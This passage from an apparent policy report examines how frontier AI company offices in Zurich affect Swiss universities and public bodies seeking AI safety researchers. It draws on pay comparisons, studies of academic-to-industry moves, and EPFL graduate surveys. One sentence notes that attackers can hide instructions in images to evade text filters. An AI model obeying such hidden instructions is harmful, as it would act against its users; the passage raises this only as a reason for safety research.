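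### The research line from the Vision Transformer to multimodal models

The Zurich teams' interest in images goes back to Google. In 2020 Google researchers, several of them in Zurich, published a piece of capabilities research called the Vision Transformer. Most image-recognition networks at the time passed small filters across a picture to find edges and textures. The new network cut the picture into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels, turned each square into a list of numbers and processed the lists as a sequence. After training on very large collections of images, it matched or beat the best older networks and needed less computing power to train.

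*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words: Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale* has twelve authors, including five of the seven people whose moves launched the newer offices: the three who joined OpenAI, Minderer at Microsoft and Houlsby at Anthropic. Microsoft's other two had worked on audio, so it is unsurprising that all three companies started with multimodal research in Zurich. Companies that build an office around a few senior researchers tend to get more of the kind of research those people already do. Houlsby had lived in the Zurich region for over ten years, according to Greater Zurich Area's *Anthropic in Greater Zurich*, so Anthropic may have chosen the city partly because he was there.

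This specialism could still be useful for safety. Models that can read images create a new risk because an attacker can hide instructions in a picture, where a text filter would not check. Google DeepMind's safety scientist in Zurich would work on images, video and audio as well as text, and Microsoft AI had listed its Multimodal Safety job as open to Zurich since at least June 2026. If the offices develop a distinctive line of safety research, it will most likely be in this field.

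Published papers are an imperfect check on how much of the work is safety research. Papers often list an author's employer but not the city, and a large paper can have authors in several countries. They also cover only work that companies are willing to publish. A Gemini Safety researcher could spend a year making a model harder to abuse, and the result might appear only in the product.

### Whether a safety mission makes all the work safety research

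Anthropic would probably object to classifying its pretraining team under capabilities. Anthropic's *Join the team making AI safe* addresses applicants for every job, and the company describes pretraining in Zurich as a contribution to "safe, steerable, and trustworthy AI systems". Greater Zurich Area likewise says the local team focuses on developing large models safely and responsibly, and does not mention multimodal pretraining.

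A serious argument supports this language. Anthropic works as a single team on a few large projects, so its alignment researchers depend on the models its pretraining staff build. The company's founders also speak of a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company that competes successfully pushes its rivals to raise their standards. If that works, even a faster training method could make AI safer overall.

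A company's mission is too loose a test of whether a job is safety research. Google DeepMind calls safety and ethics its highest priority in the advertisement for an engineer to help Gemini design posters. Microsoft includes a paragraph about controllable, "safety-aligned" AI in an advertisement for a computer networking job, one of the Zurich advertisements published with Microsoft AI's *Member of Technical Staff, Data Research Engineer*. If a stated mission were enough, nearly every technical job in these offices would count as safety research. Capabilities work can also add to the problem that safety researchers are trying to solve, since a more powerful model can do more damage when it fails.

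Anthropic makes the distinction when it hires, with separate jobs for alignment, interpretability and safeguards whose tasks differ from those in pretraining. In its 2025 announcement, it credited alignment and interpretability research with improving Claude's performance and reliability. By the logic of the objection, a critic could use this to count all of Anthropic's safety research as capabilities work.

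Someone who spends five years in Zurich making training runs faster becomes an expert in training runs, whether or not Anthropic is right that its pretraining does more good than harm. The Swiss government might value that expertise, because an assessor needs to know how companies build models. But it does not replace experience in testing whether a model is dangerous, and the company would still decide what the expert could publish.

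### What the advertisements miss

Job advertisements describe the roles a company wants to fill, and its current staff may do different work. None of the seven founding researchers needed to answer a public advertisement, and Microsoft's chief of AI approached former colleagues directly. Companies can also move staff between offices. In March 2026 Anthropic was hiring a manager for internal mobility in the United States, which suggests that transfers were common enough to need one. An alignment researcher who transferred from San Francisco to Zurich would not appear in any count of Zurich vacancies.

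New employees don't always do the job in the advertisement. In July 2025 Anthropic asked people applying for a pretraining job which teams or projects interested them most, so some of those hired may have ended up elsewhere in the company. Advertisements can also contain mistakes. Microsoft advertised a Zurich job monitoring hardware health with the same list of responsibilities as a networking job, so at least one of the lists was probably a copying error.

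Errors like these matter most for a small office. If two of Anthropic's roughly 20 technical staff in Zurich moved from pretraining to interpretability, the share of the team working on safety research would rise by about 10 percentage points without any new job advertisement.

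## Economic theory and studies from elsewhere: what high-paying research employers do to a local talent market

When a company that pays several times the local rate opens an office beside a university, the university's losses tend to come before any benefits. The company can hire a postdoc within months. The benefits that defenders of the Zurich offices expect take years, because new students have to finish their degrees, and company researchers have to decide to leave before they can teach or start something of their own.

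Most of the evidence comes from North America, where companies hired many AI researchers from universities in the 2010s. Researchers who leave universities for companies earn far more and publish far less. The effect on a whole city is much less clear, and the studies mostly count papers, patents and start-ups, which are poor measures of AI safety research.

### How a local office changes a graduate's choice

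American companies paid high salaries in California long before they opened offices in Zurich. With an office in Zurich, a graduate no longer has to emigrate to earn one. In the simplest economic model, a researcher stays at the university if

university pay + value of independence > company pay − cost of moving

The value of independence is how much pay a researcher would give up each year to choose her own research, and the cost of moving is how much she would give up each year to stay where she lives. A local office cuts the cost of moving to roughly zero and changes nothing else.

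Suppose Mira, the hypothetical ETH graduate, could earn CHF 92,500 a year as a postdoc at ETH or CHF 280,000 at a frontier AI company in either California or Zurich. If she would give up CHF 100,000 a year to stay in Switzerland, the California job is worth CHF 180,000 to her. Her decision then depends on how much she values independence.

| Value of independence to Mira (CHF a year) | Worth of the ETH job to her (CHF a year) | Without a Zurich office | With a Zurich office |
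|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 142,500 | California | company in Zurich |
| 120,000 | 212,500 | ETH | company in Zurich |
| 200,000 | 292,500 | ETH | ETH |

The two salaries come from real advertisements, but the other numbers are hypothetical. ETH loses Mira because of the office only if she values independence at about CHF 120,000. If she values it at CHF 50,000, she would have left ETH anyway, and the office keeps her in Switzerland. The model suggests that the offices harm universities most when they hire graduates with a partner, children or parents in Switzerland, who would have refused to move abroad for the same job.

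Crowding out spreads when other employers have to raise pay to keep their staff. At Zurich's banks and software firms, salaries for AI specialists would rise. Public employers such as ETH and the federal administration have fixed pay scales, so their salary data would show almost none of the effect. Instead, their posts would stay vacant for longer, more candidates would turn down offers and shortlists would be weaker.

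Talent hoarding is a more hostile version of crowding out. International Center for Law & Economics' *Gotta Catch 'Em All* describes a working paper in which Shaolong Wu and Zefan Qian argue that large companies sometimes hire top researchers mainly to keep them from rivals. The article casts doubt on this claim, and quotes the economist Ronald Coase on his colleagues' habit of blaming monopoly for whatever they don't understand. If hoarding happened in Zurich, companies would employ well-known researchers who neither publish nor contribute to products. Hoarding is more plausible as a tactic against other AI companies than against a university group, which has no products to compete with theirs.

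### What it would cost to match an offer

In May 2026 Anthropic offered CHF 280,000 to 680,000 a year for a pretraining researcher in Zurich. The job did not require a doctorate, so a doctoral student could apply.

The ETH AI Center pays its doctoral fellows the highest of ETH's five rates for doctoral students, CHF 73,100 in the first year and CHF 83,500 in the third (ETH Zurich, *ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships 2026*, 2025). Its postdocs earn CHF 92,500, rising to CHF 97,200 (ETH Zurich, *ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026*). Many doctoral students in Switzerland earn much less. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the main public funder of research, raised its minimum doctoral salary to CHF 50,000 in January 2026 (SNSF, *Salary increase for doctoral students*). EPFL pays a flat CHF 55,000 (EPFL, *SNSF is increasing the minimum salaries for doctoral students*), which is one fifth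 of Anthropic's lowest salary.

A federal policy specialist's pay is harder to estimate because the 2026 pay table from the Eidgenössisches Personalamt, the federal personnel office, has 38 classes and doesn't list occupations. Class 23, with a maximum of CHF 149,807, is a reasonable guess for a specialist with a master's degree. In a 2023 example from the office, a candidate with a master's degree and four years of relevant experience would start on CHF 98,700 in a post with a maximum of CHF 150,000.

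| Post | Annual pay (CHF) | Anthropic's minimum as a multiple | Anthropic's maximum as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH AI Center doctoral fellow, first year | 73,100 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| ETH AI Center postdoc, first year | 92,500 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| federal specialist, starting pay in the 2023 example | 98,700 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| federal specialist, maximum of class 23 in 2026 | 149,807 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

A new PhD graduate would presumably start near the bottom of Anthropic's range, so the multiples for the minimum are the better guide. A doctoral student also earns a degree from the job. Even so, the gap is very large by the standards of Swiss public pay. Before local and family supplements, an official would need a post in class 35 to earn Anthropic's minimum. The maximum for class 38, the highest class, is CHF 405,656, well below the middle of Anthropic's range. The federal pay table for 2027 hardly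 changes this. Class 23 will run from CHF 97,231 to CHF 155,569, according to the public-service union transfair's *Lohntabelle Bund 2027* (September 2026).

A university safety group with three doctoral students and two postdocs, all in their first year on the ETH AI Center's rates, would pay CHF 404,300 a year in salaries. Matching Anthropic's minimum for all five would cost CHF 1.4 million a year, about CHF 1 million more. Matching the maximum would cost CHF 3.4 million, about CHF 3 million more. These figures exclude the employer's social contributions.

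Even a group leader with the extra million would be unwise to spend it this way. For CHF 1.4 million, ETH could pay about 17 people in the same mix of posts. Matching Anthropic's minimum salary to keep one postdoc would cost an extra CHF 187,500, enough to hire two more postdocs.

ETH's pay rules would probably prevent even a generous donor from raising a safety group's salaries enough to compete with high-paying employers. ETH's executive board sets the rates for doctoral students and postdocs under ETH Zurich's *Verordnung über das wissenschaftliche Personal der Eidgenössischen Technischen Hochschule Zürich* (2014). Pay for staff on the graded scale is slightly more flexible. Omnilex's *Art. 26 PVO-ETH* (2002) lets ETH exceed the maximum for a grade by up to 10% to attract or keep someone with special qualifications, but only with the consent of the board that oversees the federal institutes.

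Private companies can set their own pay, but they also struggle to compete for staff. Pascal Kaufmann complains that an American group thirty metres away pays several times as much, which roughly fits these figures. Anthropic's minimum is about two and a half times the average pay of CHF 113,600 for an AI engineer in Switzerland. According to ICTjournal, Kaufmann also told the NZZ that the fight for the best people had gone on for many years, which suggests Google is more responsible than the newer offices. Kaufmann is a founder competing for the same staff, so he loses when a candidate turns him down, even if Switzerland loses nothing.

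### How often researchers leave universities

Universities don't have to match company pay in full, because many researchers accept less money for more freedom. The best evidence on how many comes from the United States, where *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to official payroll records from 2001 to 2021. The best-paid 1% in industry earned $1.94 million in 2021, compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in universities, in 2015 dollars. Yet only about 3.4% of AI academics moved to industry each year by the early 2020s, up from 2.2% a decade or so earlier.

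Among American researchers under 40, the annual rate of leaving for industry rose from about 4.4% in 2010 to 6.6% in 2021. A safety group of five would lose someone about once every three years at the 2021 rate, compared with once every four and a half at the 2010 rate. The increase is large, but the head of such a group could not detect it from so few departures. Each departure would still remove a fifth of the staff. Zurich's current rate may be higher, since the American data end before ChatGPT's release and the pay rises that followed.

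Some researchers are also more likely to leave than others. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed 60,701 researchers through the employers named on their papers and found that 8% had moved from universities to industry. Highly cited researchers and those working in deep learning, the method behind current AI models, were especially likely to move. A follow-up, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), found that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to move. ETH and EPFL employ many people who fit this description, so an average rate probably understates their losses. The 8% figure is itself likely to be too low because, as Akcigit and colleagues point out, people who leave universities publish much less, so a method based on papers loses track of them just after they move.

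A single successful paper can be enough to attract a recruiter. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists from 2005 to 2020 to compare people whose papers a leading AI conference accepted with similar people whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The two groups should be alike in talent and ambition, so the difference is mostly due to the publication.

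Safety researchers publish at many of the same conferences, so a good paper on attacks against language models probably advertises its author too. Recognition also helped some people stay in universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found that, after a publication, women who were students or postdocs became more likely to get a post leading to a permanent professorship.

American departure rates don't translate directly into Swiss losses, because ETH expects most junior researchers to leave. Its ordinance limits employment as a doctoral student or postdoc to six years, and its postdoc advertisement describes the job as a stepping stone to leading a company research laboratory, among other careers. A postdoc who joins Google at the end of her contract would have had to leave anyway. Independent research depends more on whether strong candidates apply for the next vacancy and whether anyone good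 enough remains for the few permanent posts. The clearest sign that the offices were crowding out Swiss research would be a search for a professor or senior scientist that failed because the chosen candidate took a company job.

### More students and immigrants, after a delay

High pay also attracts people into a field. Akcigit and colleagues counted about 7,500 AI researchers in American industry in 2001–2010 and 18,000 in 2011–2021. About 4,300 of the additional researchers were born in the United States, so roughly six in ten were born abroad. Higher pay presumably drew some of the new researchers, but AI also became far more exciting in those years, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

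Companies employed 48% of American AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019. In North America, the proportion of new AI PhDs who took company jobs rose from about a fifth in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Because the field has grown so much, universities' smaller share of it does not necessarily mean that they have fewer AI researchers than before.

In Zurich, this mechanism would show up as more applications to AI degree programmes and more researchers moving to Switzerland. Immigration can respond within months, but training takes much longer. A student who began a bachelor's degree in autumn 2025 because OpenAI and Anthropic had opened offices there would finish a master's around 2030 and a doctorate around 2034. Any students whom Google drew to the subject in its first decade in the city are already in the labour market.

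Switzerland's openness to European workers should speed up the adjustment. A company that needs 100 researchers can hire from all of Europe instead of taking them all from ETH, so local pay doesn't have to rise as much as it would in a closed market. Switzerland does restrict work permits for people from outside Europe. Anthropic offers to sponsor visas in Zurich, but warns that it can't do so successfully for every candidate.

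The number of training places sets another limit. The ETH AI Center planned to fill only five to eight doctoral fellowships for 2026, and the same number of postdoc positions. If twice as many people applied, the centre could choose better fellows, but it couldn't take more of them without more funding. Each new doctoral student also needs a supervisor, and few professors work on AI safety. More applicants would therefore mainly improve the quality of a Swiss safety group's recruits, and many of those recruits might leave for the company salaries that attracted them to the subject.

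### What companies share and what they keep

Knowledge can spread from a company laboratory through papers, joint projects and conversation. Defenders of the offices rely heavily on this spillover, but researchers publish much less after they join a company. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved to another university, a fairer comparison than with those who stayed put because both groups had chosen to change jobs. Three years after the move, those who joined industry wrote about 65% fewer papers a year than would otherwise have been expected, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish at all. Their earnings were 63% higher.

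The same researchers produced 530% more patents a year. The percentage is large partly because academics file few patents, and the chance of patenting anything in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. A patent makes an invention public, but it is a poor substitute for a safety paper, because a company can patent a training method more easily than the finding that its model helps people make weapons.

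Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the public loses about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year in total because researchers move to top companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers who joined companies initially had more influence, as measured by citations, but that this advantage shrank the longer they stayed. The 2025 follow-up found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move.

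Spillovers could still be occurring in Zurich. Researchers can teach each other a great deal in conversation without publishing it, and physical closeness matters most for that kind of knowledge. If so, ETH groups working near the companies' specialisms would learn new techniques earlier than similar groups in cities without such offices. Counting papers written jointly by researchers at a company's Zurich office and a Swiss university would be easier, but it would miss what they share only in conversation.

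Companies dominate model building much more than publishing. They produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but Akcigit and colleagues found that companies accounted for only about a third of AI papers by 2020. Universities can therefore still do a lot of research, but they increasingly study models built elsewhere. A Swiss safety researcher without access to those models might learn more from a nearby AI company than an economist would.

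Companies also choose different safety problems. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that their safety research concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, and gives less attention to problems in use, such as bias. This matters in Switzerland because a federal office has to decide whether a system is fit for a particular purpose, such as sorting asylum files or tax returns. Swiss researchers who study such questions would be harder to replace with company research than those who work on alignment methods.

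### Returning to a university or starting a company

A researcher who leaves a university may come back with skills that she could not have learned there. Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of the American AI researchers who left universities remained in industry over the next five years. At most about 30% therefore returned, and the share may be lower because some researchers may have dropped out of the records. Jurowetzki and colleagues also found that some researchers returned to universities, but fewer than left.

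Even on the optimistic reading, a single safety group would regain few people. If a group of five loses one person every three years, and three in ten of them eventually return to it, the group regains one person about every ten years. The wider Swiss system could regain more, since a researcher who left ETH might return to EPFL or join a federal office. But moving from Anthropic's minimum salary to a first-year postdoc salary means a pay cut of two thirds. Returns are more likely at senior level, where universities can offer a permanent post and a research group.

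Dual affiliation would spare professors the choice between leaving and returning, and those who keep a part-time university post can still supervise doctoral students. Akcigit and colleagues report that American academics in AI earned a growing share of their income from second jobs after 2017, although the payroll records miss most consulting work. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reports that some professors have seen no change in how readily companies offer formal joint posts, while Bari, of New York University, thinks these posts have declined because competition for talent is so intense. In Zurich, more joint posts would ease the shortage of teachers but make it harder to tell whose research is independent.

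Former employees may also found companies. *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (Gofman and Jin, 2022) reviews earlier work on how established companies help and hinder start-ups. Babina and Howell found that a company's research spending led its employees to start more businesses, and Jin found that the prospect of funding or a takeover by a technology giant encouraged founders. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales argued that large platforms create a "kill zone" in which nearby start-ups struggle. A Swiss start-up founded by former Google staff would be evidence of a spillover, but it would add very little to Swiss AI safety expertise if it generated advertisements rather than, for example, testing models for hospitals.

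Anthropic's Zurich office is too new to have many former employees, so Google's, which has been open for more than twenty years, is a much better test of whether researchers who leave go on to teach or to advise public bodies in Switzerland. If few former Google researchers have done so, there is little reason to expect more from the newer offices.

### Losing the teachers

When a professor leaves, future students are also affected. Gofman and Jin counted 211 full or partial departures of AI professors from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Of these professors, 149 took industry jobs and 62 started AI companies. Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 AI start-up founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018.

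Universities that lost more tenured professors later produced fewer founders. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures reduced the number of founders by nearly 5%. Founders from the affected universities also raised 20% less early funding, a drop of about $1.66 million. The effect appeared among students who graduated four to six years after the departures, most of whom never had the chance to learn from the professors who left. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect.

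Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Universities that lost professors did not attract fewer winners of prestigious AI doctoral fellowships, so the best students don't seem to have gone elsewhere. Start-ups in other areas of information technology did not suffer, which makes a general decline at those universities unlikely. The effect was no larger for start-ups in the university's own city, and 87% of the founders had started their companies elsewhere. The loss of specialist teaching is therefore the most convincing explanation, although the study can't rule out every other difference between the universities.

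The effect would be almost impossible to detect in the records of a single university such as ETH. The 84 universities produced an average of six AI founders each, so a 5% drop is about a third of a founder per university over nine years.

These numbers may understate how vulnerable AI safety is. A university with ten deep learning professors still has nine if one leaves, but if only one professor supervises theses on, say, attacks against language models, the subject may disappear from the university when that person goes. Rebuilding a team is also harder than filling a single post, and the essay on Schneier on Security argues that teams do the most important work in science.

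But the finding applies to Zurich only if professors leave. The newer offices began with researchers from Google DeepMind, and most of the dispute in Switzerland is about graduates. Doctoral students at ETH can spend up to 30% of their working time on teaching and general duties, so their departures could leave fewer people to teach tutorials. The American evidence suggests that such departures do less damage. Gofman and Jin found no significant effect when untenured faculty left, though some of them may have left because their universities denied them tenure.

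If a Swiss safety professor had joined a company in 2025 and the American pattern held, the damage would appear among students who graduate between 2029 and 2031. It would not be visible in current graduate numbers, but resignations and cuts in professors' working hours would be much earlier warning signs.

### A comparison that would fit Zurich

None of these studies compares a city before and after a foreign company opened a research laboratory there. The American studies also mostly follow people who work for American companies. The United States keeps both the researcher and control of the research when an academic in Pittsburgh joins Google, but Switzerland may keep only the researcher when an academic in Zurich does the same.

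A better test would compare fields that the Zurich offices hire from, such as computer vision, a long-standing specialism of the Zurich teams, with fields that they don't, such as structural engineering. If crowding out were strong, the difficulty of filling postdoc vacancies at ETH should have increased more in vision than in structural engineering after Google's AI research team started in 2016. Adding a university with a similar vision department but no frontier company nearby would help to separate the effect of the offices from that of the worldwide AI boom. Researchers would also have to track where each person who declined an ETH post went, because a candidate who chose London instead would not be evidence of crowding out by the Zurich offices.

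Even this design would be hard to use for AI safety alone. If Switzerland had 50 young academics in the field, the American rates would imply about two departures to industry a year at the 2010 level and three at the 2021 level. Distinguishing a difference that small from chance would take many years of records.

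## Graduate surveys and career records: where ETH and EPFL graduates go

Nobody has published a count of the ETH and EPFL graduates who join large technology companies. The NZZ wrote in October 2026 that exact figures do not exist, according to Netzwoche. The closest substitute is a survey of EPFL's class of 2022. About a year after finishing, almost four in ten of the PhD graduates who responded were living outside Switzerland. Of those working in Switzerland, at most a quarter worked for employers headquartered abroad.

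EPFL carried out that survey in 2023, before OpenAI and Anthropic came to Zurich. It gives some idea of where graduates went when Google was already a large employer in the city, but it can't show what the newer offices have changed.

### One director's observation

The claim that many graduates go to the big companies is based largely on Andreas Krause's remark to the NZZ that a large share of ETH AI Center graduates do so. Krause heads the centre and hears where its graduates go next, so he is unlikely to be wrong about the general direction. But he gave no figure or time period, and a "large share" could mean a third or three quarters.

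It is also unclear whom Krause meant by graduates. He may have meant only fellows from the centre's own small programme, or also the many other doctoral students its professors supervise. The NZZ gave Google and IBM as examples of the companies. IBM is not one of the four frontier AI companies in this dispute, so some of the movement Krause sees may be unrelated to those four.

Krause also has an interest in warning about lost talent, since it strengthens the case for public money. Daniel Naeff, a colleague who heads innovation and entrepreneurship at the centre, takes a more favourable view. In Greater Zurich Area's *Greater Zurich's AI surge*, he concedes that not everyone benefits equally when talent and companies arrive from abroad, but finds turning away from innovation far less appealing.

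Krause is right that control of the technology ends up in the United States, since a researcher in Google's Zurich office doesn't choose when Google releases a model. But Switzerland loses control only if these graduates would otherwise have built something there, and ICTjournal points out that Switzerland has no AI company of comparable size. Partly in response, ETH and EPFL set up the Swiss AI Initiative, which supports an open model called Apertus. A graduate who joins Google reduces Swiss control mainly if she would otherwise have worked on Apertus rather than, say, for a bank.

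Graduates can also found companies, and Greater Zurich Area credits ETH with more than 40 spin-offs and start-ups in 2025. Start-ups often end up abroad, though. ICTjournal reports that the president of the Swiss Startup Association blamed a lack of capital and of appetite for risk for driving some AI companies to Silicon Valley. Startupticker's *High share of Swiss alumni working for start-ups abroad* used Crunchbase, a business database, to find about 700 alumni of Swiss universities in start-ups. It found that 57.4% worked for Swiss start-ups and 42.6% for foreign ones, with a lower foreign share among ETH and EPFL alumni. Most were founders or managers, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary employees.

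The centre could replace Krause's impression with a figure with little effort, by asking all its former fellows where they work and publishing how many are at a company in Switzerland, a company abroad, a university, a public body, a non-profit or a start-up. Outsiders could make a rougher count from the lists of former members that many research groups keep on their websites. However, these lists often stop at the first job, and in a group with ten former members, each person accounts for ten percentage points.

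### EPFL's class of 2022

EPFL wrote to everyone who completed a master's degree or doctorate there in 2022, nine to eighteen months after they left. *Survey report on the professional integration of EPFL graduates* (Ory, 2024) gives the results for all subjects together.

| | Master's graduates | PhDs |
|---|---|---|
| Class of 2022 | 1,248 | 453 |
| Valid answers | 559 (45%) | 151 (33%) |
| Living outside Switzerland | 24.3% | 38.4% |
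| Same, among Swiss citizens and permanent residents | 9% | 24% |
| Same, among other foreigners | 37% | 41% |
| Private-sector share of employees in Switzerland | 86% | 71% |
| Employer with headquarters abroad, among those working in Switzerland who gave their pay | 52 of 315 | 15 of 77 |

The PhD figures are uncertain, partly because two thirds of the PhDs did not answer. Ory gives a margin of error of 6.5 percentage points, which covers chance but not any difference between people who answer surveys and people who don't. In the previous year's report, EPFL (2023) found that 40.4% of the class of 2021 had left Switzerland, compared with 30.1% of the class of 2020. A ten-point rise in one year is more likely to be mostly noise than a real increase in departures.

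Of the 58 PhDs living abroad, 52 were foreigners without permanent residence in Switzerland. The country still loses the money it spent on training those who left, but it could not have counted on keeping most of them.

When EPFL asked graduates who had left Switzerland for a single reason, 28% said they could not find the kind of opportunity they wanted there, and 22% said the most interesting one came from another country. These answers offer some support for defenders of the Zurich offices, since a well-funded research office in the city might have kept some of these people.

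Of the 49 PhDs in this class with a job outside Switzerland, 28 worked as academic researchers and only 18, about 12% of everyone who answered, worked for private companies. This fits the defenders' argument less well, because they assume that without a Zurich office to join, graduates would join the same companies in London or California. Google's presence in Zurich may itself have kept the number of company jobs abroad low, and the share could be higher in AI than in chemistry or civil engineering.

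The figures on employers also set a rough upper limit on the number who joined frontier AI companies in Switzerland. Fifteen PhDs reported working in Switzerland for an employer with headquarters abroad. Ory's breakdown omits six others who did not disclose their pay. If all six also had foreign employers, the total would be 21 of the 83 PhDs employed in Switzerland, or 25%. If respondents were typical, between 45 and 63 members of the whole class took jobs in Switzerland with foreign employers, across all industries, not only technology.

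This ceiling is consistent with Krause's comment, which was about AI specialists. Only 12 of the 44 new PhDs in computer and communication sciences answered the survey, and EPFL does not publish results by doctoral programme because the groups are too small. All 12 could have joined Google in Zurich and still fit within the 15.

EPFL seems to have better data on employers than it publishes. Ory reports that five companies, all large technology multinationals or management consultancies, paid 13 of the 15 highest salaries among master's graduates in Switzerland. EPFL must therefore have a record of graduates' employers. It could probably publish the number of graduates at large technology companies without identifying anyone, at least if it combined several years.

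The results may also understate the pull of Zurich on ETH graduates, because EPFL is at the other end of the country, while ETH graduates can take a job at Google in Zurich without moving. Of the 335 employed EPFL master's graduates who stayed in Switzerland, 96 worked in the German-speaking part, which includes Basel and Bern as well as Zurich.

### Fewer people in academic research

Two longer trends in Ory's report could be read as the losses that critics describe. The share of employed PhDs working as academic researchers a year after their doctorate fell from 44% in the class of 2015 to 32% in the class of 2022. Ory attributes the most recent part of this fall mainly to fewer PhDs becoming academic researchers in Switzerland. The share of master's graduates who went on to a doctorate also fell, from 29.4% in the class of 2014 to 17.2% in the class of 2022.

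Both figures cover all subjects, including some, such as architecture, from which AI companies hire few graduates. They therefore can't show whether Google's rapid expansion in Zurich during much of this period contributed to the trends. A shortage of research posts or better pay in industry generally would produce the same trends. Only a steeper fall in computer science than in other subjects would point to the AI companies, but the published figures for each subject are too small to compare from year to year.

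The figures suggest that computer science loses most of its potential researchers after the master's degree. Only 7 of the 56 computer science master's graduates who answered had started a doctorate, six of them outside EPFL, whereas about half of those in physics and chemistry had. If an independent AI safety group struggles to find Swiss-trained doctoral students, most of the missing candidates probably left academia after their master's. They would have gone to various employers, including banks and software firms, and many never had the research record that a frontier company looks for.

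### The national survey and longer careers

The Federal Statistical Office invites everyone who graduates from a Swiss university in an even-numbered year to take a survey, so it has no separate cohort for 2023 or 2025. The class of 2024, surveyed in 2025, is the first whose answers could reflect the arrival of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Those results show a worse job market for graduates. According to the Federal Statistical Office's *Rise in unemployment among higher education institution graduates between 2023 and 2025* (2026), 6.4% of university master's graduates were unemployed one year after graduation, up from 3.9% two years earlier. Le News' *Graduate unemployment rises dramatically in Switzerland* (2026) reports that unemployment rose from 2.1% to 4.8% in engineering and from 4.5% to 6.8% in the natural and exact sciences. The share of engineers who had trouble finding a job that matched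 their ambitions rose from 22.9% to 43.3%.

If foreign companies were causing a general shortage of technical graduates, these figures should have fallen. A federal office looking for a capable engineer with a master's degree therefore probably had more candidates in 2025 than in 2023. The figures don't show whether it could find someone able to test a frontier model, because such specialists can be scarce while many other engineers are looking for work, and a handful of AI researchers would not noticeably change a national average. Companies might also be hiring fewer beginners because of AI, but an official at the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs said there was no clear evidence of a link, according to Le News.

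*Premier emploi après les études* (Diem and Bucher, 2023) uses the national survey to describe the first jobs of 473 computer science master's graduates from the class of 2020. About 4% had found their job through a profile on a professional networking site, compared with 1% of all university graduates. Recruiters who approach people online therefore account for few first jobs, though they may matter a great deal for well-known researchers. Previous contact with the employer matters more. In EPFL's class of 2022, a third of employed master's graduates had already worked for their employer, nearly always during an internship or a thesis.

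A first job is a poor guide to a career. Two thirds of 2018 graduates had changed jobs within five years, according to the Federal Statistical Office's *Two-thirds of higher education graduates change jobs within five years* (2025). A survey one year after graduation would count a postdoc as a university researcher even if she joined Google in her third year, and a Google employee as a loss even if he later returned to ETH.

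In January 2022, EPFL Alumni surveyed 29,630 people who had graduated between 1980 and 2019 about their careers. Only 11.9%, or about 3,500, answered. They were well integrated in the labour market and earned more than the Swiss average, but graduates with successful careers may have been more likely to respond. Sequoia, an American venture capital firm, reports that Google hires the most technology staff in Zurich, ahead of the banks UBS and Credit Suisse, and that ETH contributes 28% of the local talent pool. These figures date from about 2023 and come from an investor, so they are weak evidence. If the 28% figure is even roughly right, most of the people Google could hire locally did not study at ETH.

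International trackers don't show where graduates go either. Stanford HAI's figure of near-zero net migration for Switzerland covers everyone from new PhDs to senior inventors, regardless of which country they trained in.

### Departures from Google DeepMind

In August 2026 Fortune published figures on how AI researchers move between companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The figures came from Zeki, the British data company whose records Stanford HAI also used. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and customer-facing staff.

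In 2022–23 Google DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires in a region that covers Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. In spring 2023, it was hiring about 12 people worldwide for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. Of those who left in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

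A company's share of hires can fall even as it hires more people. If all the companies together had hired 100 people in the first period and 300 in the second, Google DeepMind's hires would have risen from 49 to about 56. Its research and engineering staff was still growing by about 27% a year.

None of these figures is specific to Zurich. Zeki's region includes London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, as well as Paris and Tel Aviv. Specialists in language and multimodal models made up 19.2% of the people who left the company and 15.6% of those who joined, and computer vision specialists also made up a larger share of leavers than of joiners. Most of the researchers who founded the newer Zurich offices come from these fields, so the pattern faintly resembles Zurich's. But the figures are worldwide, and a gap of 3.6 percentage points is too small to support conclusions about one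 city.

Since 60% of leavers went to three companies, at most 40% can have gone to universities or public bodies, and the true share must be lower because others joined or founded start-ups. The people Google DeepMind hired are of more interest to Swiss universities than the leavers, because any hired straight from a doctorate are part of the loss that critics complain about. Nolan does not report where the hires came from.

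Nolan's account also suggests why a safety researcher might want to leave. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and could hold some back for six months, which made it harder to publish work exposing weaknesses in the company's products. A university would offer such a researcher more freedom, but those who left for Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI still had to follow a company's rules.

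### Work permits for graduates from outside Europe

Mira, the hypothetical ETH graduate from Poland, can work in Switzerland under its free movement agreement with the European Union (EU). Citizens of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the other members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), have similar rights. An equally qualified Indian classmate needs a work permit. Swiss officials call countries outside the EU and EFTA "third countries", and 52 of the 151 PhDs in EPFL's survey came from one.

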